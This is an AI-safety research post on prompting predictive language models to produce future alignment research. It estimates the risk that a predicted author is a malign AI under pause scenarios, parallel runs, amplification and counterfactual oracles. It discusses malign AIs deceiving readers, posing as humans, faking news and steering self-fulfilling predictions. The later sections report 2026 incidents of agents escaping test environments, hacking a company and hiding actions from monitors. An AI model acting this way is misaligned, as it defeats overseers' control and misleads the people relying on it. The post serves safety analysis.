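The dates of the forecasts matter too, because the survey closed on May 11, 2026, before the report that moved the faster forecast. For that report, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders mostly can't check the estimate.

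Other commentators are less sure about 2027. Zvi's newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in that year at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than in the benchmarks behind such forecasts, and that the gap is growing. There is also some evidence that the surveyed experts underestimated the pace of progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model on May 8, while the survey was still open. Naam's objection applies to this result too, since it comes from a benchmark.

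A prompt writer using these forecasts to choose a date should lean towards a nearer one, months away rather than Jermyn's five years. A date that is too distant may put a malign AI's text in front of readers, which is worse than wasting some research by choosing one that is too near.

### Finding out what the model believes

The AI share depends on the model's beliefs, which may match neither forecast. Those beliefs may also be out of date, since the model's training text stops at a cutoff and opinion about AI progress has moved quickly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which made the faster forecast, reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly and that it was somewhat more confident in them, because three methods of forecasting automated coding gave similar dates. At the time, its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before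 2029. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues write, he and all his co-authors expected one in 2027. A model whose training text ended in the summer might therefore allow a noticeably longer horizon than one whose text ended in the winter, unless it had drawn its own conclusions from the evidence.

Asking the model when AGI will arrive is a poor way to find out. A predictive model would predict what somebody would write in reply, which reflects the opinions in its training data. A chat model may give whatever answer its developer trained it to give. The tense tests showed a similar gap between what models state about the current year and how they write.

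A better approach would be to have the model continue texts whose endings depend on what AI has done by the date of the text. A prompt writer could date a news page one, two, five and ten years ahead, and measure the probability the model assigns to a report that an AI company has replaced its researchers with AI. Hubinger and colleagues list two similar tests for authorship among their open problems: measuring the probability a model assigns to the words "this was written by an AI", and prompting a model with a description of a very advanced invention to see whether its output credits humans or AI. Repeating either test at several dates would show roughly when the model predicts AI will take over the work.

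These measurements would not give the AI share itself, because they would count harmless AI authors along with malign ones and miss any malign AI that the model predicts will pose as a human. But if the model predicts that most posts from 2029 will be openly AI-written, 2029 is too late for a prompt that needs a human author.

### How far ahead models can predict

The value of a distant date also depends on whether the model can predict that far. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues could cite only models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which forecast world events much worse than groups of human experts. Models have since improved. Forecasting Research Institute's *how well can large language models predict the future* presents results from ForecastBench, which tracks models' forecasts of real events. One reader of the results remarked that nearly every leading model from six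 months earlier beat the public's median forecast when it could use tools, but a model that simply continues a prompt has no tools.

Such an overall score does not show how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. A benchmark can also only score forecasts whose dates have passed, so no model released in 2025 or 2026 has a score for a forecast five years ahead, let alone 20. Models trained only on old text could in principle be scored on forecasts that far ahead. But the ChronoGPT version trained on data up to 1999 is too weak to show how accuracy declines, because it was already wrong about the 2000 election.

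Accuracy about events is an imperfect guide to the value of predicted research, because a post that nobody ever writes can still contain a correct proof. It matters more whether the predicted research improves as the date gets later. If a model has too little information about 2045 to predict how the field will have advanced, its post from 2045 may be a present-day post with a later date on it. Choosing a nearer date would then sacrifice much less research quality than the difference in years suggests.

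It would be fairly safe to test whether later dates produce more advanced articles on a capable model trained only on text up to, say, 2015. Researchers could ask it for technical articles dated 2016, 2018 and 2020, remove the dates, and have specialists judge which are the most advanced. If the specialists find no difference, a prompt writer using that model loses almost nothing by choosing the nearest date.

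## Building longer research from short predictions

A prompt writer who keeps to near dates may still want 20 years of research, and several short predictions might seem to add up to it. Suppose a model has predicted the posts on the Alignment Forum five years from now. There are four ways to build on them, which are easy to confuse. The prompt writer can:

- continue the timeline, by leaving the posts under their future date and asking for the forum five years after that
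- re-import the research, by presenting the posts as published today and asking again for the forum in five years
- ask a new question, by reading the posts and then writing a fresh prompt that doesn't contain them
- train the model on the posts and repeat the process with the new model.

Another approach is to run many short predictions side by side, so that none builds on another.

### Continuing the timeline

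In the running example, the chance that no malign AI appears in five years is 0.98^5, or about 90%. Over four five-year stretches in a row, it falls to 67%, so the AI share for ordinary posts in year 20 is 33%, the same as for a single 20-year jump.

The two figures match because of the chain rule of probability. The probability of two events is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. A model that predicts 20 years in five-year steps, each given the steps before it, therefore draws 20-year histories with the same probabilities as a model that predicts all 20 years at once. Because each step is conditioned on the earlier ones, an AI that appears in year 4 is still there in year 9.

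The only gain from working in stages is that the prompt writer can inspect the text at each stage and abandon any timeline that seems to contain an AI. If inspections in years 5, 10 and 15 caught every malign AI, the share of remaining timelines with one in year 20 would fall to 10%, because only an AI from the last five years could remain. If each inspection caught half of the AIs present, the share would be 18%. It would stay at 33% if the AIs hid perfectly, and an AI that writes to manipulate its readers has good reason to hide.

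Inspecting the text can also be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading what the model predicts a malign superintelligence would write is "always fatal". If so, a human inspector would discover the AI too late. A program could instead test each timeline for AI authorship and show people only those that pass, though it would miss an AI posing as a human.

Using the chain rule this way also requires the model to treat its own earlier posts as real. If it recognises them as its own, it may start predicting its own writing. Any continuation would then count as correct, because the model's output is the thing being predicted. Hubinger and colleagues think this could well happen, since fakes are often easier to spot than to make.

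A long chain makes the model more likely to recognize its own writing, because the prompt contains years of it. The text may also be too long for the prompt. When observations don't fit in a prompt, Hubinger and colleagues suggest training the model on them instead. But if the observations are the model's own predictions, this means training the model on its own output, which has further problems.

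### Presenting future research as today's

Re-importing treats the posts predicted for five years ahead as if they already existed today, so that the next prediction again needs a horizon of only five years. Jermyn considered this in his follow-up post and rejected it, because if research from the future suddenly appeared today, a powerful AI would almost certainly be involved.

Suppose humans had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing five years of research overnight, which is generous. That equals the 0.1% floor in the running example, so the AI share is 50% after one import. If a second import is just as improbable for humans, the odds of an AI author rise another thousandfold and the AI share reaches 99.9%.

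Importing the research in smaller pieces doesn't help. A single idea that humans had a one-in-ten chance of finding today raises the share to only 1%, but three such ideas, if independent, bring it back to 50%.

These figures apply at the moment of the import. Five years after one import, the share for ordinary posts is 55%. If the prompt writer had instead asked for the forum ten years ahead under its true date, the share would have been 18%.

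Hubinger and colleagues point out a limit on this compounding. Eventually the model will predict, correctly, that a predictive model like itself produced the research. If it gives a 1% probability to somebody already using a harmless predictive model in this way, the probability it gives to malign AI is 8% after one import and 9% after two, and further imports barely change it. But the limit depends on how much more probability the model gives to harmless predictors than to malign AIs, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that it may not expect the predictor to be aligned. Even if the predictor is harmless, the model is still predicting the output of another AI, which may itself be predicting a malign one.

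### Asking a new question

Jermyn does allow a prompt writer to use the answer to one question to think of a better one. If the predicted posts report that a line of research failed, the writer can ask next about an alternative. Each prompt starts from the real present, so it never includes research that appeared overnight and needs an explanation. In the running example, the AI share for posts five years ahead is 10% in every round.

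It is hard to keep an earlier answer out of the next question. If a prompt asks what researchers wrote about a concept that nobody has invented yet, it presents that concept as existing, which is re-importing on a small scale. The writer has to phrase the question in terms that today's researchers might use.

This limits how much research the rounds can build up. The predicted researchers start from today's knowledge each time and have to redo any work that the question leaves out. A good question can save them from dead ends but can't give them five years of results. People who read the answers can build on them as fast as they can understand and check the work.

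A malign AI that wrote one answer could also use it to influence what the reader asks next. Over four rounds of five years each, the chance that at least one answer came from a malign AI is 34%.

### Predictions that make themselves true

People who read a prediction may act on it and so change what happens. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts share prices for users who trade on its answers. If the model predicts a fall, the users sell and the price falls. A prediction is a *fixed point*, or self-fulfilling, if it is still correct once people have read it.

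A prediction that affects its own outcome may have several correct answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a startup founder asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. If the answer is 10%, people stop putting money and effort into the company, and 10% is right. If it is 90%, the company gets enough support to make 90% right. An answer of 80% also comes true, but only precariously.

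All three answers are honest, but they don't score equally well. A common measure of a forecast's error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The expected error is 0.09 for 10% or 90%, and 0.16 for 80%. Minimising this error therefore favours 10% and 90% over 80%, but it doesn't favour the company's success over its failure. The model's choice between 10% and 90% would decide the founder's future on grounds unrelated to her question.

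Minimising error can even favor a false answer. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening if the forecast is 0%, and this chance rises evenly to 80% as the forecast rises to 100%. The only honest forecast is 50%, the fixed point at which the forecast equals the resulting chance. Its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 0% is wrong, because the event then has a 20% chance of happening, but its expected squared error is only 0.20. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves more generally that, under reasonable assumptions about how the world reacts to forecasts, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point.

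*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the danger as an incentive to make the world more predictable. Hubinger and colleagues add that predictable worlds are not usually good, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Readers would presumably refuse to act on a prediction that looked catastrophic, but their refusal would only favor predictions that look good to them, and people judge complicated futures poorly.

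It is unclear whether a language model would behave this way. Its training text already exists, so a prediction can't change which answer is correct, and training doesn't reward the model for influencing events. But training also contains no cases where a prediction should have influenced the world and did not, so it doesn't teach the model to ignore its influence either.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* discusses several ways a model might answer a question when the answer depends on its own prediction. It might predict how people usually react to such output. It might do the same but keep only the predictions that would come true. Or it might search directly for a fixed point, which is more dangerous because nothing keeps the result close to an ordinary future. Preliminary tests suggested that GPT-3, a model from 2020, did the first, but this is weak evidence about more capable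 models.

Feeding predictions back into the model gives it more opportunity to steer what it has to predict later. Each output becomes part of the next prompt, so a model that optimizes for later accuracy could produce early posts that make the later ones easy to predict. A forum that repeats itself is easier to predict than one where somebody makes a breakthrough, so the prompt writer might not get the research they wanted. Hubinger and colleagues think that even a model that optimizes only for the accuracy of its current output might do this, if it cannot tell which step of the chain it is at or cooperates with copies of itself at other steps.

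Future researchers will probably use predictive models too. To predict their posts, the model may have to predict the model outputs they read, including its own. A prompt writer can therefore run into fixed points even without feeding any predictions back into the model.

### Predicting a world where nobody reads the answer

One reply is the *counterfactual oracle*, which *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) tests in a small experiment. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how a separate part of the system occasionally hides the oracle's answer from its users. The developer scores the oracle only on those occasions. Since the oracle can't predict when they will occur, its best policy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to steer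 because what happens after people read an answer no longer affects the oracle's score.

The experiment used 26 fictional companies whose profits partly depended on the forecast. When people saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. So if a company would have made $100 million with nobody seeing the forecast, a perfect counterfactual oracle predicts $100 million, and the company then makes $130 million. A forecast of $175 million would have been self-fulfilling. The oracle avoids pushing the profit up to $175 million, but its published forecast is $30 million too low.

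Heitzig objects to counterfactual answers because someone who has read the answer is no longer in the world it describes. He proposes that the oracle instead report a range, set by a fixed mathematical rule that leaves the oracle no discretion. For simple questions, under a mild assumption, the range runs from the probability if no answer is given to the fixed point that repeated asking would reach. If the founder would have a 30% chance without an answer, and the answers would settle at 10% with repeated asking, the oracle reports 10% to 30%.

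The objection is weaker for research, because a correct proof stays correct whether or not anybody in the predicted world reads the model's output. Counterfactual answers are therefore more useful for obtaining alignment research than for forecasting share prices. Heitzig's ranges are harder to use here, since a researcher wants one article rather than a set of possible articles.

Ordinary language-model training already resembles the counterfactual design, because the model's output can't affect text that already exists. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* notes that keeping to that design prevents the developer from training the model on people's ratings of its answers, and may make the model worse at predicting futures in which people use it. The design also might not work on a very capable model. In a forum exchange headed *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit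 assignment?*, one commenter argues that such a model could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling predictions exist, even if it never saw one in training.

A prompt writer can't change how the developer trained the model but can describe a world where people ignore its output. Hubinger and colleagues warn that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer from this description that a deceptive AI has already taken over. To avoid this, they suggest that the people in the prompt commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain number. The prompt then gives that number as the result. If the real users have made the same commitment, it isn't strange for the people in the prompt to have made it.

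If the draw is truly random, the number is equally likely with or without a malign AI, so reporting it leaves the AI share unchanged. But the model may assign some probability to an AI having tampered with the generator. Suppose the number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming up in a fair draw, and the model assigns a 10% probability to a malign AI rigging the draw if one exists. At a horizon of zero, the AI share rises from 0.1% to 9%. A coin toss would raise it only to 0.11%, but users who keep the commitment would have to throw away half of their answers.

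A very unlikely draw could also lead the predicted people to suspect that they are in a simulation and behave differently. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned that other predictive models might exist in the predicted world. Those models' predictions might include the first model's output and people reading it, in which case the output still affects events. They conclude that the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI, because ignoring one model is not enough.

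### Training the model on its own output

*Imitative amplification* is the best-known way to build on a model's output by training. A person divides a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model and combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. The new model can help with harder questions, and the process repeats. If this works, later rounds build on earlier ones without the model having to predict text from a distant date.

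*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) also gives a more general reason to train a model on its own output. It argues that a model trained only to predict recorded data has trouble simulating a successful agent, even at large scale. In one kind of failure, the model writes something without any basis, then treats it as evidence that the agent knew something. According to the paper, retraining the model on its own outputs addresses such failures.

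Hubinger and colleagues have two main objections to amplification for predictive models. Training on AI-written text makes the model more likely to predict an AI author. It also makes the model more likely to predict itself in particular, which brings back the problem of several fixed points. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* similarly argues that training on text that language models wrote or influenced partly undermines the assumption that a model ignores the consequences of its predictions, but leaves open how much this matters in practice.

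They also offer a partial defence for the case where the model notices that it is in an amplification process and tries to predict the final result. The developer was going to get that result anyway, so predicting it early should be no more dangerous than carrying out the process, and might make training faster. The safety of the predictions then depends on whether amplification itself is safe.

This defence fails if the model predicts anything else, such as a malign AI that is only pretending to take part. Each later model tries to predict where the whole process ends, so one such prediction could corrupt every round after it.

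Early predictions can also change the final result, depending on how people divide up the questions. To add eight numbers, a person can ask one copy of the model for the sum of the first four and another for the sum of the rest, and those copies can divide their shares again. Each question is smaller than the one it came from, so the process ends with pairs of numbers and only one total is consistent. But if the person answers "What is the best plan?" by asking a copy the same question, any plan is consistent as long as every copy gives it.

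Hubinger and colleagues accept that amplification should in theory have only one fixed point if questions are divided strictly enough. In practice, the process stops after a limited number of rounds, and people may not always manage to divide every question into smaller ones. The early models' guesses could then determine which fixed point the process reaches. Research seems especially vulnerable to this because it is often hard to know in advance which smaller questions would answer a larger one. Hubinger and colleagues think amplification might conceivably overcome these problems, but they are pessimistic about it for predictive models.

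### Many short runs in parallel

Hubinger and colleagues see more promise in dividing the research into parts and making a separate short prediction for each. Every prediction starts from the real present, without access to the others' output, so the improbabilities of the predictions don't accumulate.

The risk still accumulates for the people who read the results. If each run independently has a probability p of predicting a malign AI, then n runs contain n times p such AIs on average. That average reaches one after 1/p runs. In the running example, p is 2.1% for ordinary posts one year ahead, so this takes about 48 runs. The chance of at least one malign author is 19% after ten runs and 64% after 48.

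Dividing the research into short runs doesn't lower the chance of meeting a malign AI. Twenty runs of one year each have a 35% chance of containing at least one, compared with 33% for a single run of 20 years. But dividing does reduce the proportion of the text that a malign AI writes. Only about one short run in 48 has a malign author, whereas a third of the predicted posts in year 20 do. Short runs are therefore much better if one bad answer does limited damage, but they don't help if reading a single bad answer is fatal.

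The calculation changes if the risks are correlated. Suppose the model assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to malign AIs appearing within the year, and the prompt writer doesn't know which but thinks there is a 2.1% chance that it is 1. Then there is a 2.1% chance that all 48 runs have a malign author, and otherwise none do. The expected number of runs with a malign author is still about one, but the chance of getting at least one falls from 64% to 2.1%, and further runs don't increase it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts similar so that the risks are more likely to be correlated.

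That only helps with the prompt writer's own uncertainty. When the uncertainty is the model's, each run samples a new possible world. This applies even to facts about the present. A malign AI either exists today or doesn't, but a model that assigns a 0.1% probability to one existing will include one in about one run in a thousand. The AI share in the running example is a probability the model assigns, so the limit of 48 runs applies to it in full.

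Majority voting can reduce this risk. The prompt writer asks the same question in three separate runs and accepts an answer that at least two of them give. If p is 2.1% and the runs are independent, the chance that two or more have a malign author is 0.13%. On average, this happens once in about 770 questions, whereas without voting one question in about 48 has a malign author. Voting triples the number of runs, and it doesn't help when the risks are fully correlated, because then either all three runs have malign authors or none do.

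Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. It could work for a choice between two research plans, but three researchers who write about the same problem will produce three different articles. If the human answers differ and the malign ones agree, two malign answers may win even in a larger vote. Hubinger and colleagues point out that voting is safe only if predicting a malign AI does no harm when its answer loses. The prediction might still do harm if the predicted AI would try to hack the computers that the model runs on.

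Even with voting, parallel runs add breadth but not depth. Suppose a result needs three discoveries, each taking a year and depending on the one before. Forty-eight predictions of the coming year may all contain the first discovery, but none is likely to contain the third. Because the runs start from the same knowledge, many will also repeat each other's work unless the prompt writer directs them to different topics.

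How much this matters depends on whether alignment research divides into separate problems. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict promising ways to divide it. But they conclude that most schemes for dividing a hard problem are unavailable, because those schemes put the answer to one part into the prompt for another. People can read the 48 reports and combine them, but then the next step can't start until they finish. Predicting the later discoveries without that wait requires a longer horizon, and therefore a future in which malign AIs take longer to appear.

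## Describing a world where AI development has paused

Research that takes 20 years of sequential work needs a prompt dated 20 years ahead, and by then a malign AI may well exist. A prompt writer can try to keep the date and remove the danger by describing a world in which nobody has built such an AI. The prompt might open with news reports of an earthquake that destroyed the factories that make AI chips, and end with the heading of a forum post from 2046. This is a *pause conditional*, a conditional that describes a world where AI development has stopped or slowed greatly. It lowers h, the yearly chance that a malign AI appears, without changing the horizon.

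### From an export ban to 2,000 years without machine learning

The mildest scenario Jermyn proposes is a ban on exporting chip designs. American companies design most of the chips for machine learning, and factories abroad make them. If the United States banned the export of the designs, manufacturers would need a few years to build new factories in the country. Jermyn thinks this would be plausible to a model, since the United States has a long history of protectionist policies and could call the chips a matter of national security.

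Suppose that, in the running example, the ban has a one-in-five chance of happening and holds h at zero for three years. The AI share for ordinary posts eight years ahead then falls from 15% to 10%, about what the writer would otherwise get at five years. The ban is likely enough that the floor hardly affects the result, but it delays the rise in AI share by only three years.

Hubinger and colleagues list events that would slow AI for longer:

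- a natural disaster that destroys the chip factories
- a diplomatic crisis that damages supply chains
- a large rise in the price of computing
- a catastrophic solar flare
- an AI winter, a long stretch in which funders lose interest in the field, as they did in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s.

An event is suitable if it would hold AI back substantially and the model doesn't assign it too low a probability. The prompt writer doesn't have to want it to happen. They even consider an all-out nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work for a long time. They note that nuclear war is "not that unlikely" and that predicting one is very different from starting one.

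Jermyn's more ambitious idea is to change what people want. A religion might emerge that teaches that only the products of human work have dignity, and become influential enough to turn civilization away from AI and towards, for example, human exploration of space. Alignment researchers in that world could have thousands of years to work on the problem.

*Conditioning Generative Models* describes the most extreme world, in which humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors, a number ordinary microprocessors passed in the 1970s, become controlled substances. Regulators oversee software that performs optimization as strictly as aircraft software, and humanity spends 2% of its GDP on alignment. These measures last for 2,000 years. People sometimes break the ban, but nobody builds a system with human-level abilities. In the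 year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on how to align a superhuman AI, with proofs. Others spend a century building machines to check the proofs, and independent researchers read the book and agree with it. The prompt describes this history, and the language model then has to produce the textbook's contents.

Jermyn recognizes that 2,000 years might still be too few. The most likely worlds containing such a textbook could then be ones where someone secretly built an AI or where the researchers are confused. He would ask for several textbooks from worlds with different timelines and budgets, compare them, and check the proofs by computer. That should catch confused researchers, but I expect it to be less reliable against an AI that hides a flaw outside the proofs.

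The ban would also have to be extremely effective. If h, the chance that a malign AI appears in a given year, is 0.1%, the chance that one appears within 2,000 years is 86%. To keep that chance below 10%, h would have to be no more than about one in 19,000.

### How much a pause lowers the AI share

In the running example, a prompt for a full solution to alignment in 20 years has an AI share of 71%, because humans have only a 20% chance of finding one by then. Suppose the prompt also contains reports of a pause that begins right away and lasts for all 20 years. The model gives this pause a 5% probability, and the pause lowers h from 2% to 0.1% a year. Only a malign AI that already exists could fake the reports, and it would always do so.

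Three kinds of history now lead to the text in the prompt and a solution:

- A malign AI exists already, fakes the pause and writes the solution. The probability of this is q, or 0.1%.
- No malign AI exists yet and the pause is real, but one appears during the 20 years anyway and writes the solution. The probability is 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.0198, or about 0.1%.
- The pause is real, no malign AI ever appears, and humans write the solution. The probability is 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.980 × 0.2, or about 0.98%.

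The AI share is the first two as a fraction of all three. Describing a pause reduces it from 71% to 17%, even though a pause probably won't happen.

The result changes completely if the model thinks a malign AI is more likely to exist already.

| Chance that a malign AI exists already (q) | AI share without the pause | AI share with the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 71% | 17% |
| 1% | 72% | 53% |
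| 2.5% | 73% | 73% |
| 5% | 74% | 85% |

When q is 5%, the probability of a malign AI faking the pause is 5%, while that of a real pause in which humans succeed is 0.93%. Reporting the pause therefore makes the output more dangerous. The floor determines whether the remedy works.

Conditioning on a pause in AI development is mainly useful for distant dates. Without a pause, the odds that a malign AI exists after 20 years are about one to two. With a pause, they are roughly the probability that a malign AI exists today divided by the probability of the pause. The pause therefore helps only if the model assigns it at least twice the probability of a malign AI existing today. The difficulty of the request doesn't change this threshold, because it multiplies both sets of odds equally, but a nearer date raises it. After five years, the odds without a pause are only about one to nine, so the pause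 would have to be roughly ten times as likely as a malign AI existing today.

If the pause is likely enough, waiting longer can make the output safer. Without a pause, moving the request for a full solution from 20 years ahead to 50 raised the AI share from 71% to 78%. If a pause lasting all 50 years still has a 5% probability, the share is 13%, because humans have more time and hardly any malign AIs appear. A 50-year pause is presumably less likely than a 20-year one, though, and if its probability is 2%, the share is back to 17%.

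The table also assumes that an existing AI would always fake the pause. If q is 5% but such an AI would fake this particular pause only one time in ten, the share with the pause is 39% instead of 85%.

### Plausible events first

According to Jermyn, the predicted history should put ordinary events before strange ones. It should first make AI unlikely through something plausible, such as the export ban, then have society turn against AI, and only then describe the long period of research. If the history starts with several improbable, related changes in human values, the most likely explanation is an AI manipulating humanity behind the scenes.

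The rule is about when events happen in the predicted world, so rearranging the sentences of a prompt isn't enough. Suppose people alone have a 10% chance of bringing about a religious turn against AI within ten years, while any malign AI that exists by then would bring it about. If nothing has slowed AI down, the AI share for ordinary posts after the turn is 69%. If the 5% pause comes first, the share is 23%, because far fewer AIs that could have arranged the turn have appeared by then.

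The order does not protect against an AI that exists from the start. That AI can fake the pause and then arrange the turn, so the writer must compare q with the probability of both events together, which is 0.5%. If the turn has only a 1% chance of happening without an AI, the share is 96% without the pause and still 75% with it.

Jermyn suggests using the model to search for a likely and entirely human path away from AI. The writer would first gain a few years with a mild conditional, then explore what happens next in small steps of perhaps a month. The probabilities of the steps still multiply, so thirty-six monthly steps at 90% each have a combined probability of about 2%. Small steps help the writer find a route with a fairly high total probability, but they don't make an unlikely route more likely.

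The probability of a lasting cultural turn against AI, given a pause, also depends on the kind of pause. Such a turn is a natural next step if people stop building AI because they fear it, but an earthquake that destroys chip factories gives them no particular reason to stop wanting AI.

### When the model doubts the pause

The 5% has to be the probability that the model itself assigns to the pause. If the prompt writer believes the pause has a 5% chance but the model assigns it 0.1%, the same as the floor, the AI share is 84%, and the writer would have done better to leave the pause out of the prompt.

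Hubinger and colleagues advise asking the model for an event's probability beforehand. This is easier to do for a pause in AI development than for the existence of a hidden malign AI. A writer could have the model continue many news chronicles from the next few years and count how often AI development stops. But a malign AI that stays hidden would leave no trace in those chronicles, so the writer could rank possible pauses fairly well and still not know whether the most likely one is more than twice as likely as a hidden AI.

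Describing the pause vaguely helps. "No company has trained a larger model since 2027" could be true because of a war, a crash, a treaty or something else, so it is at least as probable as a pause with any one of those causes. Jermyn gives similar advice about a different kind of prompt in *Conditioning Generative Models*, where he expects the model to fill in whatever the writer leaves out with the most probable details. But a vague description gives the writer less control. The model might write as if a nuclear war caused the pause when the writer hoped for a treaty, and researchers would get much less done after a war.

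### The pauses of 2026

Hubinger and colleagues do not include voluntary pauses by AI companies in their list of pauses. Some companies did pause voluntarily in 2026, but only briefly.

In July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September it had 1,386 signatories. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they want to be able to slow development but aren't calling for a stop or a pause. One signatory from Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers a plan to a panicked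 response in a crisis.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the hack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller-scale training continued. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of this second pause at 11 days.

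No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

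These pauses are tiny compared with the one in the running example, which has to be worldwide, last 20 years and cut the yearly risk to a twentieth. If the whole world had stopped for six weeks, the chance of a malign AI appearing would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points.

A longer pause has some influential supporters. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other in September. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Officials met companies in December to set dates under a White House accord on AI. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) were for audits,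 board reviews and internal controls, and none was for slowing down.

A model trained on news from 2026 should assign a fairly high probability to one company pausing for a few months, and a much lower one to all of them pausing for decades. A prompt writer could start with the plausible part, in which Anthropic extends its delay past January, and then have other companies join and governments eventually agree on a limit. The early steps might not make the scenario much less plausible, but the later ones, which do the most to keep AI authors out of the predicted text, are also the least likely.

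A deliberate pause has another disadvantage. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its models got out of their test environments. If a prompt reports that every company has stopped for 20 years, the model may infer that something much worse happened, such as the escape of a malign AI. That AI would not need to fake the pause, since its escape could have caused it. This weakens the hope that an existing AI would seldom produce the reports in the prompt. A pause caused by an earthquake doesn't raise the same suspicion, but people are more likely to turn against AI for good if they choose the pause, so the prompt writer has to weigh the two.

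Most pauses would also leave existing AI systems running. Researchers in a world that stopped training new models in 2027 would probably keep using models from 2026, so some of their posts would be AI-written. Those models might be harmless, but the prompt writer would no longer be predicting a purely human author.

### How high the floor may be

In September 2022, james.lucassen and evhub called the risk of a manipulative simulation "currently very low", but much has changed since then. Business Standard reports that unreleased Claude models from Anthropic helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, a family of encryption methods. In November, thezvi's *AI #196* credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If even part of these reports holds up, people outside the AI companies know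 less than before about what the most capable systems can do.

There is also more reason to doubt that the companies would notice a malign AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The reviewers found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It has told the reviewers that it fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

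None of this puts q anywhere near 5% on its own. A malign AI contributes to the floor only if it has gone undetected and can produce the observations in the prompt. A proof is evidence of mathematical ability, but only weak evidence about a system's aims or whether it could fake 20 years of world news. The incidents are more relevant because the agents went beyond their limits, but people found out. OpenAI adds, in the statement The Tribune quotes, that in its tests it found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. I think the chance of a hidden AI capable of faking a worldwide pause is still low, but no longer safe to treat as negligible.

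The prompt writer needs the model's estimate, not mine, and a model that has read a lot about escaped agents could estimate too high a probability. News about escaped agents also makes a pause more plausible. The remedy depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it is unclear whether 2026 made pause conditionals safer or more dangerous. Nobody has measured either probability in a current model.

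### Training only on older text

Hubinger and colleagues offer only one direct way to lower the floor, which is to train the model only on older text and ask it for no predictions beyond the present. The model's q would then be roughly a well-informed person's estimate at the earlier date. If that is 0.01%, the AI share in the pause example is 10%, compared with 85% for a model whose q is 5%.

It is also easier to give a model of this kind a different past. If its training text ends in 2006, for example, the prompt can report an AI winter that started in 2008 without contradicting anything in that text. The period it predicts is already over, so its answers can't change what happened then, which removes the most direct kind of self-fulfilling prediction. This works only if the model's predictions account for the fact that it is running later than 2006.

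For the model to predict 20 years of research and stop in 2026, the developer has to discard every document written after 2006. Each additional year of serial research requires discarding another year of training text, and the most recent years have the most text. Jermyn thinks that a cutoff before the internet would probably leave too little text to train a useful model.

ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, the 2025 and 2026 models with early cutoffs, show that developers can train a working model on old text. But they are too small to show how much ability a large model would lose. To find out, somebody would have to train a large model on old text and test whether it can write about technical problems that researchers solved after its cutoff.

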